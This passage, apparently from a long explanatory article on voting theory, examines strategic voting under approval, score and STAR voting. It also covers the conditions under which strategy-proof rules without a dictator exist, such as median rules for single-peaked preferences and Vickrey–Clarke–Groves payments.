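If the others' totals for *a*, *b* and *c* are 10, 20 and 0, the voter can make up *b*'s ten-point lead over *a* only by giving *a* a 10 and *b* a 0, and *a* then wins the tie. If the totals are 0, 10 and 20, *a* cannot win, because it can reach only 10 points and *c* already has 20. The best she can do is elect *b*, which requires giving *b* a 10 and *c* a 0. She therefore has no dominant ballot, because it would have to give *b* both a 0 and a 10.

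In both cases, her honest 7 for *b* gives her a worse result than she could have had, because it is too high in one and too low in the other. Intermediate grades let her describe her opinion of *b* more accurately, but here only the extreme grades get her the best available winner.

The other two voters could produce the totals 10, 20 and 0 with the grades 0, 10, 0 and 10, 10, 0, and the totals 0, 10 and 20 with the grades 0, 0, 10 and 0, 10, 10. These are the ballots from the earlier approval example, multiplied by ten. The same conflict arises on a finer scale, even one that allows any fraction between 0 and the highest grade *m*, because the other two voters' totals can still be *m*, 2*m*, 0 or 0, *m*, 2*m*.

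### STAR voting and the place in the final

Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) argue in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* that STAR voting encourages honest and expressive ballots. The scoring round gives voters a reason to award their favourite five stars. In the runoff, a ballot that scores both finalists equally counts for neither, so voters also have a reason to use the scores in between.

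Suppose five voters score *a*, *b* and *c* from 0 to 5, and one of them again prefers *a* to *b* to *c*. The other four might cast either of these two sets of ballots.

| | Ballots with scores for *a*, *b*, *c* | Totals for *a*, *b*, *c* |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 5, 5, 4 (two voters); 0, 2, 5 (two voters) | 10, 14, 18 |
| Set 2 | 5, 4, 3; 2, 5, 4; 2, 2, 5; 2, 3, 5 | 11, 14, 17 |

In both sets, *a* cannot catch up with *c* even with five more points. So *a* can reach the final only by overtaking *b* or winning a tie with *b*, and would then face *c*.

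With set 1, the other voters split 2 to 2 between *a* and *c*, so *a* beats *c* in a final if she scores *a* above *c*. But *a* starts four points behind *b*, so she can elect *a* only if she scores *a* at least four points above *b*. The ballot 5, 0, 0 gives totals of 15, 14 and 18, and *a* beats *c* in the final by 3 to 2.

With set 2, *a* would lose a final against *c*, because three of the other four voters score *c* above *a*. The others split 2 to 2 between *b* and *c*, so she can elect *b* if *b* reaches the final. But *a* is now only three points behind *b*, and if she scores *a* more than three points above *b*, *a* reaches the final instead. The ballot 5, 0, 0 produces totals of 16, 14 and 17, and *c*, her last choice, beats *a* by 3 to 2. With 5, 3, 0 the totals are 16, 17 and 17, and *b* beats *c* by 3 to 2.

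She must therefore score *a* at least four points above *b* to get the best result against set 1, and at most three points above *b* to get the best result against set 2. No ballot does both, so she has no dominant strategy.

The tie-breaking rule does not affect this conclusion. A gap of exactly four points against set 1, or three against set 2, leaves *a* and *b* tied for the second spot in the final. Under the official protocol on the STAR Voting website, that spot goes to the candidate whom more voters scored higher, whereas an alphabetical rule would give it to *a*. Whichever rule applies, *a* misses the final if the gap is below four points against set 1, and *b* misses it if the gap is above three points against set 2.

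The Equal Vote Coalition, which promotes STAR, accepts in *Strategic STAR Voting?* that no voting system can remove every strategic incentive. It argues that the final reduces the advantage of raising or lowering a second choice's score, since a voter can support a "lesser evil" in the final without giving that candidate all five stars. This is true in the example, where a 3 for *b* is enough against set 2. But the same 3 prevents *a* from winning against set 1, so she still has to guess how the others will vote before deciding what to give *b*.

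## Having no best ballot and having a reason to lie

A voter can face two strategic problems. She may have no ballot that is best however the others vote, so she has to guess what they will do. Or the ballot that gives her the best result may place a candidate she likes less above one she likes more.

With strict rankings, a voter who has no dominant ballot has a reason to lie in some situations. Her honest ballot is not dominant, so in some situation a different ballot, which must be a false ranking, elects someone she prefers.

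Under approval voting, a voter may have to guess how others will vote without ever needing to lie. In the three-voter approval election described earlier, the voter who prefers *a* to *b* to *c* had no dominant ballot. But she could get the best available winner with {*a*} in one situation and {*a*, *b*} in the other, and both ballots are sincere.

### Several sincere ballots for one ranking

Endriss's *Vote Manipulation in the Presence of Multiple Sincere Ballots* (2007) gives two reasons why the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not directly apply to approval voting. The theorem assumes that voters submit full rankings and that each ranking has exactly one sincere ballot, and approval voting violates both assumptions. Plurality violates only the first, since a voter with a single favourite has just one sincere vote.

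Gibbard's theorem about game forms does apply, but it does not settle whether a voter without a dominant ballot can always find a sincere ballot that is good enough.

An approval ballot is sincere if it approves everyone above some point in the voter's ranking and nobody below it. With ten candidates and a strict ranking, only 11 of the 1,024 possible ballots are sincere, including the blank ballot and the ballot that approves everyone, which both amount to abstaining. Endriss says a voter has an incentive to vote insincerely only if some insincere ballot gets her a better result than every sincere one. Ruling out this incentive is a looser standard than strategy-proofness, because it lets the voter pick a different sincere ballot for each situation.

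### When the voter knows the other ballots

Suppose a voter knows how everyone else has voted, and a fixed order of the candidates breaks any ties. Let *x* be her favorite among the candidates she can elect. She can elect *x* with a sincere ballot, by approving *x* and everyone she likes better.

To see why, suppose she starts with any ballot that elects *x*, the best candidate she can get, and changes it one candidate at a time. Approving *x*, if she hadn't already, cannot stop *x* from winning. Neither can withdrawing her approval from candidates she likes less than *x*. Approving a candidate she likes better than *x* could change the result only by electing that candidate, which is impossible because she can't get anyone better than *x*.

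Under approval voting with three candidates, a voter can rule out every insincere ballot without knowing how others vote. Approving her favourite can never hurt her, and neither can withholding approval from her last choice. She only has to decide whether to approve the middle candidate, and either choice is sincere.

Brams and Fishburn prove a more general version of this result in *Approval Voting* (1978). If a voter sorts any number of candidates into at most three levels and is indifferent between candidates on the same level, every undominated approval ballot is sincere. They compare approval voting with other methods in which voters mark names without ranking them, such as plurality or a rule that everyone must vote for exactly two candidates. Only approval voting has this property for all preferences with three levels. Under plurality, for example, voting for one's second choice is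 undominated. Once a voter distinguishes four levels, every method of this kind has an undominated ballot that is insincere.

These results depend on reasonable tie-breaking. Endriss imagines a chair who picks *b* from a tie between *b* and *c*, but picks *c* from any tie that includes both *a* and *c*. Suppose *c* is one approval ahead of both *a* and *b*, and our voter again prefers *a* to *b* to *c*. If she approves *a*, with or without *b*, the chair picks *c*. She can elect *b* only by approving *b* alone, which is insincere. (Endriss's text gives the ballot as {*b*, *c*}, but that would leave *c* in the lead, as the accompanying table of results confirms.)

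### Four candidates and a tie

Endriss's four-candidate example shows how an insincere ballot can benefit a voter even when she knows every other ballot. She prefers *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*, and the other voters have given them 9, 10, 9 and 10 approvals. The table lists all her options.

| Candidates she approves | Result before tie-breaking |
|---|---|
| {*a*} | *a*, *b* and *d* tie |
| {*b*}, {*a*, *b*}, {*b*, *c*} or {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *b* wins |
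| {*a*, *c*} | all four tie |
| {*c*} | *b*, *c* and *d* tie |
| nobody, all four, {*b*, *d*}, {*a*, *b*, *d*} or {*b*, *c*, *d*} | *b* and *d* tie |
| {*d*}, {*a*, *d*}, {*c*, *d*} or {*a*, *c*, *d*} | *d* wins |

She prefers a certain win for *b* to a tie between *b* and candidates she likes less. That leaves three results worth considering: a tie between *a*, *b* and *d*, a win for *b*, and a tie between all four. Only the insincere ballot {*a*, *c*} produces the four-way tie. An insincere ballot therefore serves her better than any sincere one if and only if she strictly prefers the four-way tie to both other results.

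She cannot have these preferences if every tied candidate has an equal chance and she judges ties by their expected utility. Let *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* also stand for the four candidates' utilities. For the four-way tie to be better than the tie without *c*, *c*'s utility must exceed the average of the other three, so 3*c* > *a* + *b* + *d*. For it to be better than *b* winning for certain, *a* + *c* + *d* > 3*b*. Together these imply 3*c* − *b* > *a* + *d* > 3*b* − *c*, and hence *c* > *b*, which contradicts her preference for *b* over *c*.

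She can have these preferences if a chair breaks ties by personal taste and she is unsure of that taste. Endriss, in *Sincerity and Manipulation under Approval Voting* (2013), considers such a chair fairly realistic. Suppose her utilities are 10, 4, 2 and 0, and she thinks it equally likely that the chair ranks *a* first or that the chair ranks *c* first and *d* second.

| Result | Winner if the chair likes *a* best | Winner if the chair likes *c* best and *d* second | Her expected utility |
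|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* and *d* tie | *a* | *d* | 5 |
| *b* wins | *b* | *b* | 4 |
| all four tie | *a* | *c* | 6 |

She should therefore approve *a* and *c* but not *b*. If she knew the chair's order, a sincere ballot would be enough, by the argument for fixed tie-breaking.

Endriss used a computer program to check every situation a voter could face with a small number of candidates. With three candidates there are 19 situations, and an insincere ballot never helps the voter. With four there are 65, and the example above is the only one in which an insincere ballot can help. The number of exceptional preferences over ties grows from 1 with four candidates to 10 with five, 63 with six and 1,447 with eight.

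These exceptions don't matter if tied candidates have equal chances of winning and the voter maximises expected utility. Endriss proves that she then always has a sincere best ballot, however many candidates there are. Before she votes, one or more candidates lead, and others may be one approval behind. If she approves any leader, the best she can do is elect her favourite among the leaders, by approving that leader and everyone she likes better.

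If she approves no leader, the leaders tie with any candidates she approves from the group one approval behind. In the best tie she can produce this way, every candidate she has added is at least as good as the tie's average, since otherwise she could raise the average by dropping that candidate. Likewise, no candidate she leaves out of this group is better than the average. So she never approves one candidate in the group while leaving out another she likes more. If she likes some leader more than a candidate she has added, that leader is also better than the average, and she does better by electing a leader outright. Candidates further behind cannot win, so she can approve or omit them in whatever way keeps her ballot sincere.

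### When the voter does not know the other ballots

With four candidates, uncertainty about the other ballots can make an insincere ballot the best choice. Brams and Fishburn describe an electorate in which every voter but one is indifferent between *a* and *b* and between *c* and *d*. The remaining voter does not know which pair has more support. Suppose each candidate in the stronger pair has 60 approvals and each in the weaker pair has 40, with ties going to the later candidate in the alphabet.

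| Her ballot | Winner if *a* and *b* have 60 each | Winner if *c* and *d* have 60 each |
|---|---|---|
| {*a*} | *a* | *d* |
| {*a*, *b*} | *b* | *d* |
| {*a*, *b*, *c*} | *b* | *c* |
| {*a*, *c*} | *a* | *c* |

If she knew that *a* and *b* were ahead, she could sincerely approve *a* alone, and if she knew that *c* and *d* were ahead, she could sincerely approve everyone but *d*. But she has to cast one ballot without knowing which pair is ahead, and only the insincere ballot {*a*, *c*} gets her the best available winner in both cases.

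Such ballots can also persist when everyone votes strategically. *Approval Voting: Three Examples* (De Sinopoli, Dutta and Laslier, 2005) constructs a three-voter equilibrium, in which each voter's behaviour is a best reply to the others'. Voter 1 values *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at 1000, 867, 866 and 0. Voter 2 approves *a* and *b* with probability 3/4 and only *b* otherwise. Voter 3 approves *c* and *d* with probability 3/4 and only *d* otherwise. Voter 1's only best reply is {*a*, *c*}.

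The gain is only 0.4, from an expected utility of 917.0 for {*a*} to 917.4 for {*a*, *c*}. The consequences for the group are much larger. Candidate *b*, who would beat each of the others in a two-way majority vote, wins here with probability 1/64, while *c*, who would lose to each of them, wins with probability 31/64.

Smith's web page *Examples in which best Range Voting strategy is "dishonest" approval-style* says that voters rarely need to reverse a preference, but a simulation on the same page only partly supports this. The simulated voters have random utilities and consider the candidates in order of their chances of winning. They approve the better of the two front-runners, then each later candidate who is better than the average of those already considered. About 3% of these voters cast an insincere ballot when there are four candidates, and about 30% do when there are ten. The page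 adds that an insincere ballot usually has little chance of changing the winner.

### Smith's claims for score voting

Warren Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Range Voting, which promotes score voting (also called range voting), extended these ideas from approvals to scores in *Completion of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Voting Impossibility Theorem* (2006). He calls a ballot "semi-honest" if it never reverses a true preference and gives equal scores to any candidates the voter likes equally. It may also give equal scores to candidates she likes unequally.

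Smith claims that with three candidates, some best ballot is always semi-honest, whatever the voter knows about the other voters. She loses nothing by giving her favourite the highest score and her last choice the lowest, and the middle candidate's score then cannot be out of order. Smith also claims that the same is true with any number of candidates if she knows all the other votes. She can give the highest score to the candidate she most prefers among those she can elect, and to everyone she likes better, and the lowest score to the rest.

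A ballot that ranks the candidates in the voter's true order can still misstate how much she likes them. Smith (2005), in *Strategy in Range Voting and COAF voting systems*, simulates an election in which the voter values three candidates at 1, 0.832 and 0. One of the other two voters has a known ballot and the other votes at random. An honest score of 0.83 for the middle candidate gives the voter an expected utility of 0.8436, but a score of 0.58 gives her 0.8512. Both scores give her a higher expected utility than a score of 0 or 1.

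Smith's 2006 theorem concerns elections with four or more candidates and a voter who does not know all the other votes. She prefers *a* to *b* to *c* to *d*, and knows that the others have cast one of two sets of ballots, but not which one. Scores run from 0 to 1, and *N* is a large number.

| Other voters | If *a* and *b* are in front | If *c* and *d* are in front |
|---|---|---|
| *N* voters | 1 for *a*, 0 for the rest | 1 for *c*, 0 for the rest |
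| *N* voters | 1 for *b*, 0 for the rest | 1 for *d*, 0 for the rest |
| 1 voter | 1 for *b*, ½ for *a* and *c*, 0 for *d* | 1 for *d*, ½ for *b* and *c*, 0 for *a* |

If *a* and *b* are in front, *b* leads *a* by half a point, so she must score *a* more than half a point above *b* to make *a* the outright winner. If *c* and *d* are in front, she must score *c* more than half a point above *d*. A semi-honest ballot cannot do both, because its scores never rise from *a* to *d*, so the two gaps cannot add up to more than the whole scale, as she would need them to. The ballot 1, 0, 1, 0 does both, but scores *c* above *b* although she prefers *b*.

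The theorem extends this conclusion from score voting to every "reasonable" method that uses scores or rankings with ties. Such a method must treat all candidates alike, and if two candidates have huge blocs of supporters, neither of the other two can win. Most of Smith's remaining conditions specify how the last voter's ballot affects the contest between *a* and *b*. If she puts *a* and *c* at the top and *b* and *d* at the bottom, *a* must be more likely to win than *b*. If she submits the ranking *a b c d* instead, *b* must be at least as likely to win as *a*.

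These conditions suit methods that add up points. Under a Borda count that awards 3, 2, 1 and 0 points and splits points equally between tied candidates, the ballot with *a* and *c* on top gives *a* two more points than *b*, while the honest ranking *a b c d* gives *a* only one more. The single voter who favours *b* gives *b* one and a half more points than *a*. So the ballot with *a* and *c* on top is enough to elect *a*, but the honest ranking is not.

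But suppose a method chooses between *a* and *b* by counting how many voters prefer each. Both of the last voter's ballots put *a* above *b*, so they have the same effect, and the method is not "reasonable" in Smith's sense. The theorem therefore doesn't show that no such method could do better than score voting. Smith separately cites earlier results showing that methods that always elect a candidate who would beat every other in a two-way vote sometimes force a voter to rank someone above her favourite, even with three candidates and full knowledge of the other votes.

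Smith published the theorem in a post to the Election-Methods mailing list on 22 July 2006, not in a journal. The proof is brief, and Smith admits to simplifying the probabilities in it. The example with half-point gaps is easy to check and is conclusive for score voting. The claim that no reasonable method can do better depends on how "reasonable" is defined.

### How much the gain is worth

Advocates of approval and score voting care most about whether a voter can safely put her favourite at the top. Smith (2007) says in *Range Voting satisfies properties that no rank-order system can* that a method "avoids favorite betrayal" if a voter never has to place her true favourite below the top to get the best result she can. Approval and score voting have this property however many candidates there are and whatever the voter knows, because extra support for a candidate can only help that candidate.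 Smith uses an example with 19 voters to show that many ranked methods lack it.

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 8 | *b c a* |
| 6 | *c a b* |
| 5 | *a b c* |

Candidate *b* wins under plurality, the Borda count and instant-runoff voting. If the six supporters of *c* rank *a* first instead of *c*, *a* wins under all three methods, and the six avoid *b*, their last choice. Under approval voting, they can approve both *c* and *a*. If the other voters approve only their favourites, *a* then wins with 11 approvals to 8 for *b*, and *c* still receives their six approvals.

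That is a real gain, because a party that cannot win keeps its supporters' votes and nobody has to declare a preference they don't hold. The test does distinguish between voting rules, since plurality fails it with just three candidates. But the loose meaning of "sincere" may help approval voting pass, because a voter who approves everyone but her last choice counts as sincere however much she dislikes most of them.

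Niemi (1984), in *The Problem of Strategic Behavior under Approval Voting*, objects that "the existence of multiple sincere strategies almost begs voters to behave strategically." A voter who merely likes some candidates and dislikes the rest has a single best ballot under approval voting, but Niemi considers such preferences contrived and unlikely. A voter who makes finer distinctions has to decide where to stop approving, and she can't work that out from her ranking alone. Lehtinen summarises the dispute in *Behavioral Heterogeneity Under Approval and Plurality Voting*, saying that insincere ballots may be rare under approval voting but that even a sincere one can take much strategic thought.

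Endriss accepts this, and warns that the results on sincere ballots do not show that approval voting removes the incentive to vote strategically. Merrill and Nagel (1987), in *The effect of approval balloting on strategic voting under alternative decision rules*, find that most strategic voting under approval voting consists of approving fewer candidates, often only one. The shortened ballot is usually still sincere, but the choice to shorten it can decide the election, as it did in Gibbard's four-candidate profile.

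Niemi's objection is the stronger one for anyone who worries that strategic voting rewards the well informed and gives pollsters influence. A voter choosing between {*a*} and {*a*, *b*} needs the same information about the candidates' chances as a plurality voter deciding whether to abandon her favourite. She is better off than the plurality voter because she can support *b* without withdrawing support from *a*, but if she guesses wrong, supporting *b* can still make *a* lose.

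In *Fully Sincere Voting*, Wolitzky suggests that a voting method should make the honest ballot the best one in each situation, rather than make one ballot best in all of them. On this view, an honest voter approves the candidates she prefers to whatever would happen if she abstained. She approves only her first choice if everyone else is voting for her second, and her first two if everyone else is voting for her third. This fits the idea that an approval expresses a comparison with the likely result, but it means she cannot know which ballot is honest until she knows how the others will vote.

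## Two outcomes and limited preferences

Both theorems assume that at least three outcomes are possible and that participants may hold any preference ordering. If either assumption fails, a procedure can give everyone a dominant strategy without having a dictator. Organisers can control the number of possible outcomes through the procedure's rules, but they have much less control over what people prefer.

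### Votes between two outcomes

Suppose a club decides between *a* and *b* by majority vote, with ties going to *b*. A vote for *a* can only help *a*, so a member who prefers *a* has no reason to vote for *b*, and vice versa. The same holds if *a* is a change to the club's constitution that needs two-thirds of the votes. If nobody is indifferent, a rule for two outcomes is strategy-proof exactly when a voter who switches to an outcome can never make it lose. Weighted votes and vetoes meet this condition, but parity voting does not.

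If voters rank ten candidates but only *a* and *b* are eligible to win, a majority vote between those two is still strategy-proof. The winner is the one that more voters rank above the other. If officials instead compare the Borda totals of *a* and *b*, a voter who prefers *a* does best to rank *a* first and *b* last, whatever she thinks of the other eight. This ranked rule is manipulable, but its game form is straightforward, because that exaggerated ballot is her best one however the others vote.

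This exception does not cover an election that ends in a runoff between two finalists. Voters have no reason to lie in the final, but the first round determines who is in it, and the full procedure can elect any of the original candidates. Dasgupta and Maskin cite the 2017 French presidential election, in which Marine Le Pen reached the final although she would almost certainly have lost a direct contest with François Fillon, who was eliminated in the first round. With three candidates and no first-round majority, a runoff follows the same steps as instant-runoff voting. In the earlier nine-voter example, one supporter of *x* could therefore get *y* into the final and elected by voting for *y* in the first round.

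Splitting a decision into a series of two-way votes does not prevent strategic voting either, because the procedure as a whole can still have more than two outcomes. Suppose a committee first chooses between *a* and *b*, then between the winner and *c*, and its three members rank the options *a b c*, *b c a* and *c a b*. If all vote honestly, *a* beats *b* and then loses to *c*, the first member's last choice. If that member instead votes for *b* in the first round, *b* wins that round and then beats *c*.

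The law limits many referendums to two outcomes, but somebody has to choose the two options. If we count the people who do so as participants, the whole procedure usually has more than two outcomes, so Gibbard's theorem applies to it.

### Single-peaked preferences and the median

Some decisions involve choosing a point on a line, such as a tax rate or the site of a school along a road. A preference is single-peaked if the voter has one ideal point and, on each side of it, likes points less the further they are from it. Distance need not count equally on the two sides, so a voter whose ideal point is 5 may prefer 9 to 4. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black's 1948 work with the first discussion of such preferences and with the rule of choosing the median of the voters' ideal points.

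Suppose three voters have ideal points 2, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10. The median is 5. The voter at 9 would like a higher result, but any report above 5 leaves the median at 5, and a report below 5 lowers it. Similarly, the voter at 2 would like a lower result but can only leave the median at 5 or raise it. The voter at 5 already has the ideal result. No voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the other two report.

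A rule that chooses the mean of the three ideal points gives 5.33. The voter at 9 can raise the result to 5.67 by reporting 10, and the voter at 2 can lower it to 4.67 by reporting 0. The voter at 5 also has a reason to lie, since reporting 4 makes the mean exactly 5.

We can also think of the median rule as a series of majority votes on whether the level should be at least 1, at least 2 and so on. With single-peaked preferences, a voter whose ideal is 9 wants a yes in every vote up to 9 and a no in the last. Each vote has two outcomes, and the results are consistent because anyone who says yes to 6 also says yes to 5. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) connects descriptions of this kind, which specify the coalitions that can win, with an older one by the economist Hervé Moulin.

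Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied rules that ask each voter only for an ideal point. As Barberà and colleagues state Moulin's theorem, a rule for *n* voters with single-peaked preferences is strategy-proof, treats all voters alike and can produce every point on the line if and only if it chooses the median of the voters' *n* ideal points and *n* − 1 extra votes that the designer fixes in advance. The extra votes are known as phantom voters. With three voters, there are two phantoms, and the rule chooses the median of five votes.

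| Phantom votes | All votes in order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 10 | 0, 2, **5**, 9, 10 | 5, the ordinary median |
| 0 and 0 | 0, 0, **2**, 5, 9 | 2, the lowest ideal point |
| 10 and 10 | 2, 5, **9**, 10, 10 | 9, the highest ideal point |
| 4 and 4 | 2, 4, **4**, 5, 9 | 4, the point the phantoms chose |

The last rule keeps the status quo of 4 unless all three voters want more or all three want less. Phantom votes give no voter a reason to lie, because a voter facing two fixed votes is in the same position as one facing two more people.

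The median rule can be manipulated if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the scale measures spending on a new library, and the voter whose ideal is 9 thinks a half-equipped library is the worst use of money, so she prefers 9 to 2 and 2 to 5. If she reports 2 instead of 9, the votes become 2, 2 and 5, and the median falls from 5 to 2, which she prefers. A ballot that accepts only one number does not prevent this, because it does not restrict her preferences.

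Ranked ballots raise a further difficulty, because voters whose true preferences are limited may still submit rankings outside those limits. Dasgupta and Maskin show that electing the candidate who beats every other in a two-way majority vote is strategy-proof if voters' preferences cannot produce a cycle, in which majorities prefer *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Single-peaked preferences cannot produce one, and neither can preferences under which one of any three candidates is never ranked between the other two. They suggest that Donald Trump was such a candidate in 2016, since voters tended to rank him first or last. But their result assumes that false rankings meet the same restriction. If voters can submit any ranking, a false one may create a cycle, so Dasgupta and Maskin have to add a rule for choosing a winner in that case and an assumption about how much voters dislike risk.

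### Candidates whom voters merely like or dislike

Approval voting is strategy-proof if every voter likes some candidates equally and dislikes the rest equally. An honest voter then approves exactly the candidates she likes.

To prove this, suppose that ties go to whichever tied candidate comes first on a fixed list. If her honest ballot elects someone she likes, she cannot do better. Suppose instead that it elects *d*, whom she dislikes. Her honest ballot approves every candidate she likes and does not approve *d*, so any other ballot gives the candidates she likes no more approvals and gives *d* no fewer. The candidates she likes therefore still lose to *d*, and the winner is still someone she dislikes.

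There is no dictator, and there can be any number of possible winners. Gibbard's theorem does not apply, because a voter has a dominant strategy only if her ordering has at most two levels. If she prefers one liked candidate to another, she must decide whether to approve both, and the earlier three-voter example shows that neither choice is always best.

Such preferences are most plausible when each alternative either works for someone or doesn't. For example, people choosing a time for a meeting may care only whether they can attend. But someone who is free on both Tuesday and Thursday may prefer Tuesday and mark only that day. If the form has one box per day, her answer looks the same as that of someone who is busy on Thursday.

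### Payments

Vickrey's second-price auction can be strategy-proof without a dictator because each bidder cares only about whether she gets the object and what she pays. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear, meaning that a person's benefit is the monetary value to her of what is decided, minus what she pays. *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains* (Chatterji and Zeng, 2022) names quasi-linear and single-peaked preferences as the leading cases in which strategy-proofness does not require a dictator.

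The same idea works for group decisions. Suppose Ann, Bob and Carol choose among *a*, *b* and *c*, and value them at the following amounts.

| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Bob | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Carol | 0 | 10 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 60 | 40 |

Each person reports these values, and the option with the highest total wins. Each person then pays the amount their report costs the other two. Here *b* wins. Without Bob, *a* would have won and given Ann and Carol a total of 50, but *b* gives them only 30, so Bob pays 20. Ann and Carol pay nothing, because leaving out either of them would not make the other two better off.

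Ann prefers *a*, and she could get it by claiming it is worth 70 to her. But then she would have to pay 40, because the others get 40 from *b* and nothing from *a*. She would be left with 10 instead of the 20 she gets from *b*. Bob could avoid paying by understating the value of *b* enough for *a* to win, but he would then get nothing instead of the 30 − 20 = 10 he gets by being honest.

In general, a participant ends up with her own value for the chosen option plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount that her report cannot affect. The rule chooses the option with the highest total reported value, so if she reports honestly, it chooses the option that is best for her. Economists call these rules Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanisms.

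The payments also create problems. The 20 that Bob pays has to leave the group, because if Ann received part of it, she could gain by reporting 55 for *a*, which would leave *b* the winner but raise Bob's payment to 25. Barberà and colleagues note that the whole family of rules is also open to collusion. Here, if Carol reports 30 for *b* instead of 10, Bob pays nothing and Carol loses nothing, so both would gain if Bob paid her 10 to do this.

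No one can guarantee that people's preferences are quasi-linear, either. A losing bidder who enjoys making a rival pay more wants to bid just below the rival's bid, so she has to guess what that bid will be. A payment of 20 also deters some people much more than others when they differ greatly in wealth, which is a serious objection to using such payments in a public election.

### Several dimensions

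Suppose a council sets two amounts, spending on buses and spending on cycle paths. A voter's preferences are separable if her ideal amount for one doesn't depend on how much the council spends on the other. If every voter's preferences are separable and single-peaked in each amount, the council can set each amount to the median of the voters' reported ideals, and no voter can gain by lying.

Border and Jordan (1981), in *Straightforward Elections, Unanimity, and Phantom Voters*, proved that with separable preferences, any strategy-proof rule that chooses a point when it is everyone's ideal must decide each amount separately, using only the voters' ideals for that amount. They also proved that with even slight departures from separability, the only such rules are dictatorial.

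Their explanation uses a rule under which each of two voters decides one of the amounts. Suppose voter 1 decides how much to spend on buses and would ideally spend 5 on each item, while voter 2 decides how much to spend on cycle paths and would ideally spend 8 on each. With separable preferences, the council spends 5 on buses and 8 on cycle paths.

Now suppose voter 1 wants to spend 0.1 less on buses for every 1 that the council spends on cycle paths above 5. If voter 2 asks for 8, voter 1 can still choose any amount for buses, and a strategy-proof rule must give voter 1 the best of these, which is 4.7. But this lets voter 2 influence spending on buses, which rises to 4.73 if voter 2 asks for 7.7 instead of 8. If voter 2 judges results by their squared distance from the ideal, the false request is better, because it gives 3.27² + 0.3² = 10.78, while the honest one gives 3.3² = 10.89. Border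 and Jordan's full proof shows that every rule without a dictator can be manipulated in a similar way, however small the interaction.

Zhou (1991), in *Impossibility of Strategy-Proof Mechanisms in Economies with Pure Public Goods*, reached the same conclusion for preferences that are continuous and convex. Convexity means roughly that if a voter likes two budgets at least as much as a third, she also likes any mixture of the two at least as much. On a line, such preferences are essentially single-peaked, so a median rule is strategy-proof without being dictatorial. But Zhou proved that if the decision has more than one dimension, any strategy-proof rule is dictatorial. A council that divides a fixed budget between two services faces a one-dimensional problem, because the first share determines the second. With a third service, the problem has two dimensions and Zhou's result applies.

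Even when the options lie on a line, requiring preferences to be continuous is not enough to avoid the impossibility result. Barberà and Peleg's theorem also covers this case, and its proof uses preferences with two peaks. For example, a voter who wants either a good library or almost none has preferences with two peaks, which may still be continuous.

Separability also matters when a club elects several new members. Barberà and colleagues describe a rule under which each voter names the candidates she considers good, and everyone named by at least *q* voters gets in. The rule is strategy-proof if each voter thinks that adding a good candidate always improves a group of new members and adding a bad one always makes it worse. With such preferences, rules of this kind are the only strategy-proof ones that treat voters alike, treat candidates alike and can elect any group.

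But the result can be bad for everyone. Suppose one voter likes candidates 1 and 2, another likes 2 and 3, and a third likes 1 and 3, and each dislikes the remaining candidate so much that she would rather admit nobody than all three. With *q* = 2, all three candidates get in. The rule also depends on the club being free to admit any number of candidates. Aswal, Chatterji and Sen (1999), in *Dictatorial Domains*, show that if the club must admit at least one candidate, or can admit only so many, strategy-proofness typically requires a dictator, even when preferences are separable. And preferences often aren't separable, for instance when a voter would welcome either of two candidates but knows that they cannot work together.

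### Which restrictions still force a dictator

Whether a restriction on preferences allows a rule without a dictator depends less on how many orderings it excludes than on which ones. For example, two different restrictions on how voters rank four sites *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* each allow eight of the 24 strict orderings. In the first, the sites lie along a street in that order, and voters have single-peaked preferences. In the second, the sites lie in that order around a lake, and each voter ranks them in the order she would reach them by walking round it from her favourite, in either direction.

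| Favourite | Along a street | Around a lake |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | *a b c d* | *a b c d*, *a d c b* |
| *b* | *b a c d*, *b c a d*, *b c d a* | *b a d c*, *b c d a* |
| *c* | *c b a d*, *c b d a*, *c d b a* | *c b a d*, *c d a b* |
| *d* | *d c b a* | *d c b a*, *d a b c* |

The median rule is strategy-proof and has no dictator when voters' preferences are limited to the orderings along the street. With the orderings around the lake, any strategy-proof rule that elects an alternative whenever everyone ranks it first must be a dictatorship. Panda, Pramanik and Saxena (2025), in *Local Strategy-proofness and Dictatorship*, credit this second result to earlier work by Sato.

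Aswal and colleagues showed that any "linked" set of permitted orderings forces a dictator. Two alternatives are connected if some permitted ordering ranks them first and second and another ranks them second and first. The set is linked if we can list the alternatives so that the second is connected to the first and every later one is connected to at least two before it. With *M* alternatives, a linked set may contain as few as 4*M* − 6 orderings, which is 34 for ten alternatives. The 512 single-peaked orderings of ten points on a line do not force a dictator. Only neighbouring points are connected in these orderings, so no three points are all connected to one another, as the first three in a linked list must be. The orderings around the lake force a dictator without being linked, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

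Aswal and colleagues also found that a strategy-proof rule without a dictator always exists if everyone who ranks *a* first must rank *b* second, as on the street. Under one such rule, voter 1's favourite wins unless it is *a*, in which case all the voters choose between *a* and *b* by majority. Voter 1 then gets at least her second choice, and could not get *a* by naming something else. The other voters only ever vote between two outcomes. The rule is therefore strategy-proof and has no dictator, but voter 1 still decides nearly everything, so a rule without a dictator in the theorem's sense need not share power fairly.

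Chatterji and Zeng examine how far one can relax single-peakedness before power becomes this concentrated. In one of their examples, a town must choose a station along a railway for a sports complex. A metro also connects the central stations, so people may rank those in almost any order, while preferences over the suburban stations keep more of the single-peaked pattern. With two voters, every strategy-proof rule that uses only their favourite stations then lets one of them dictate the choice among the central stations.

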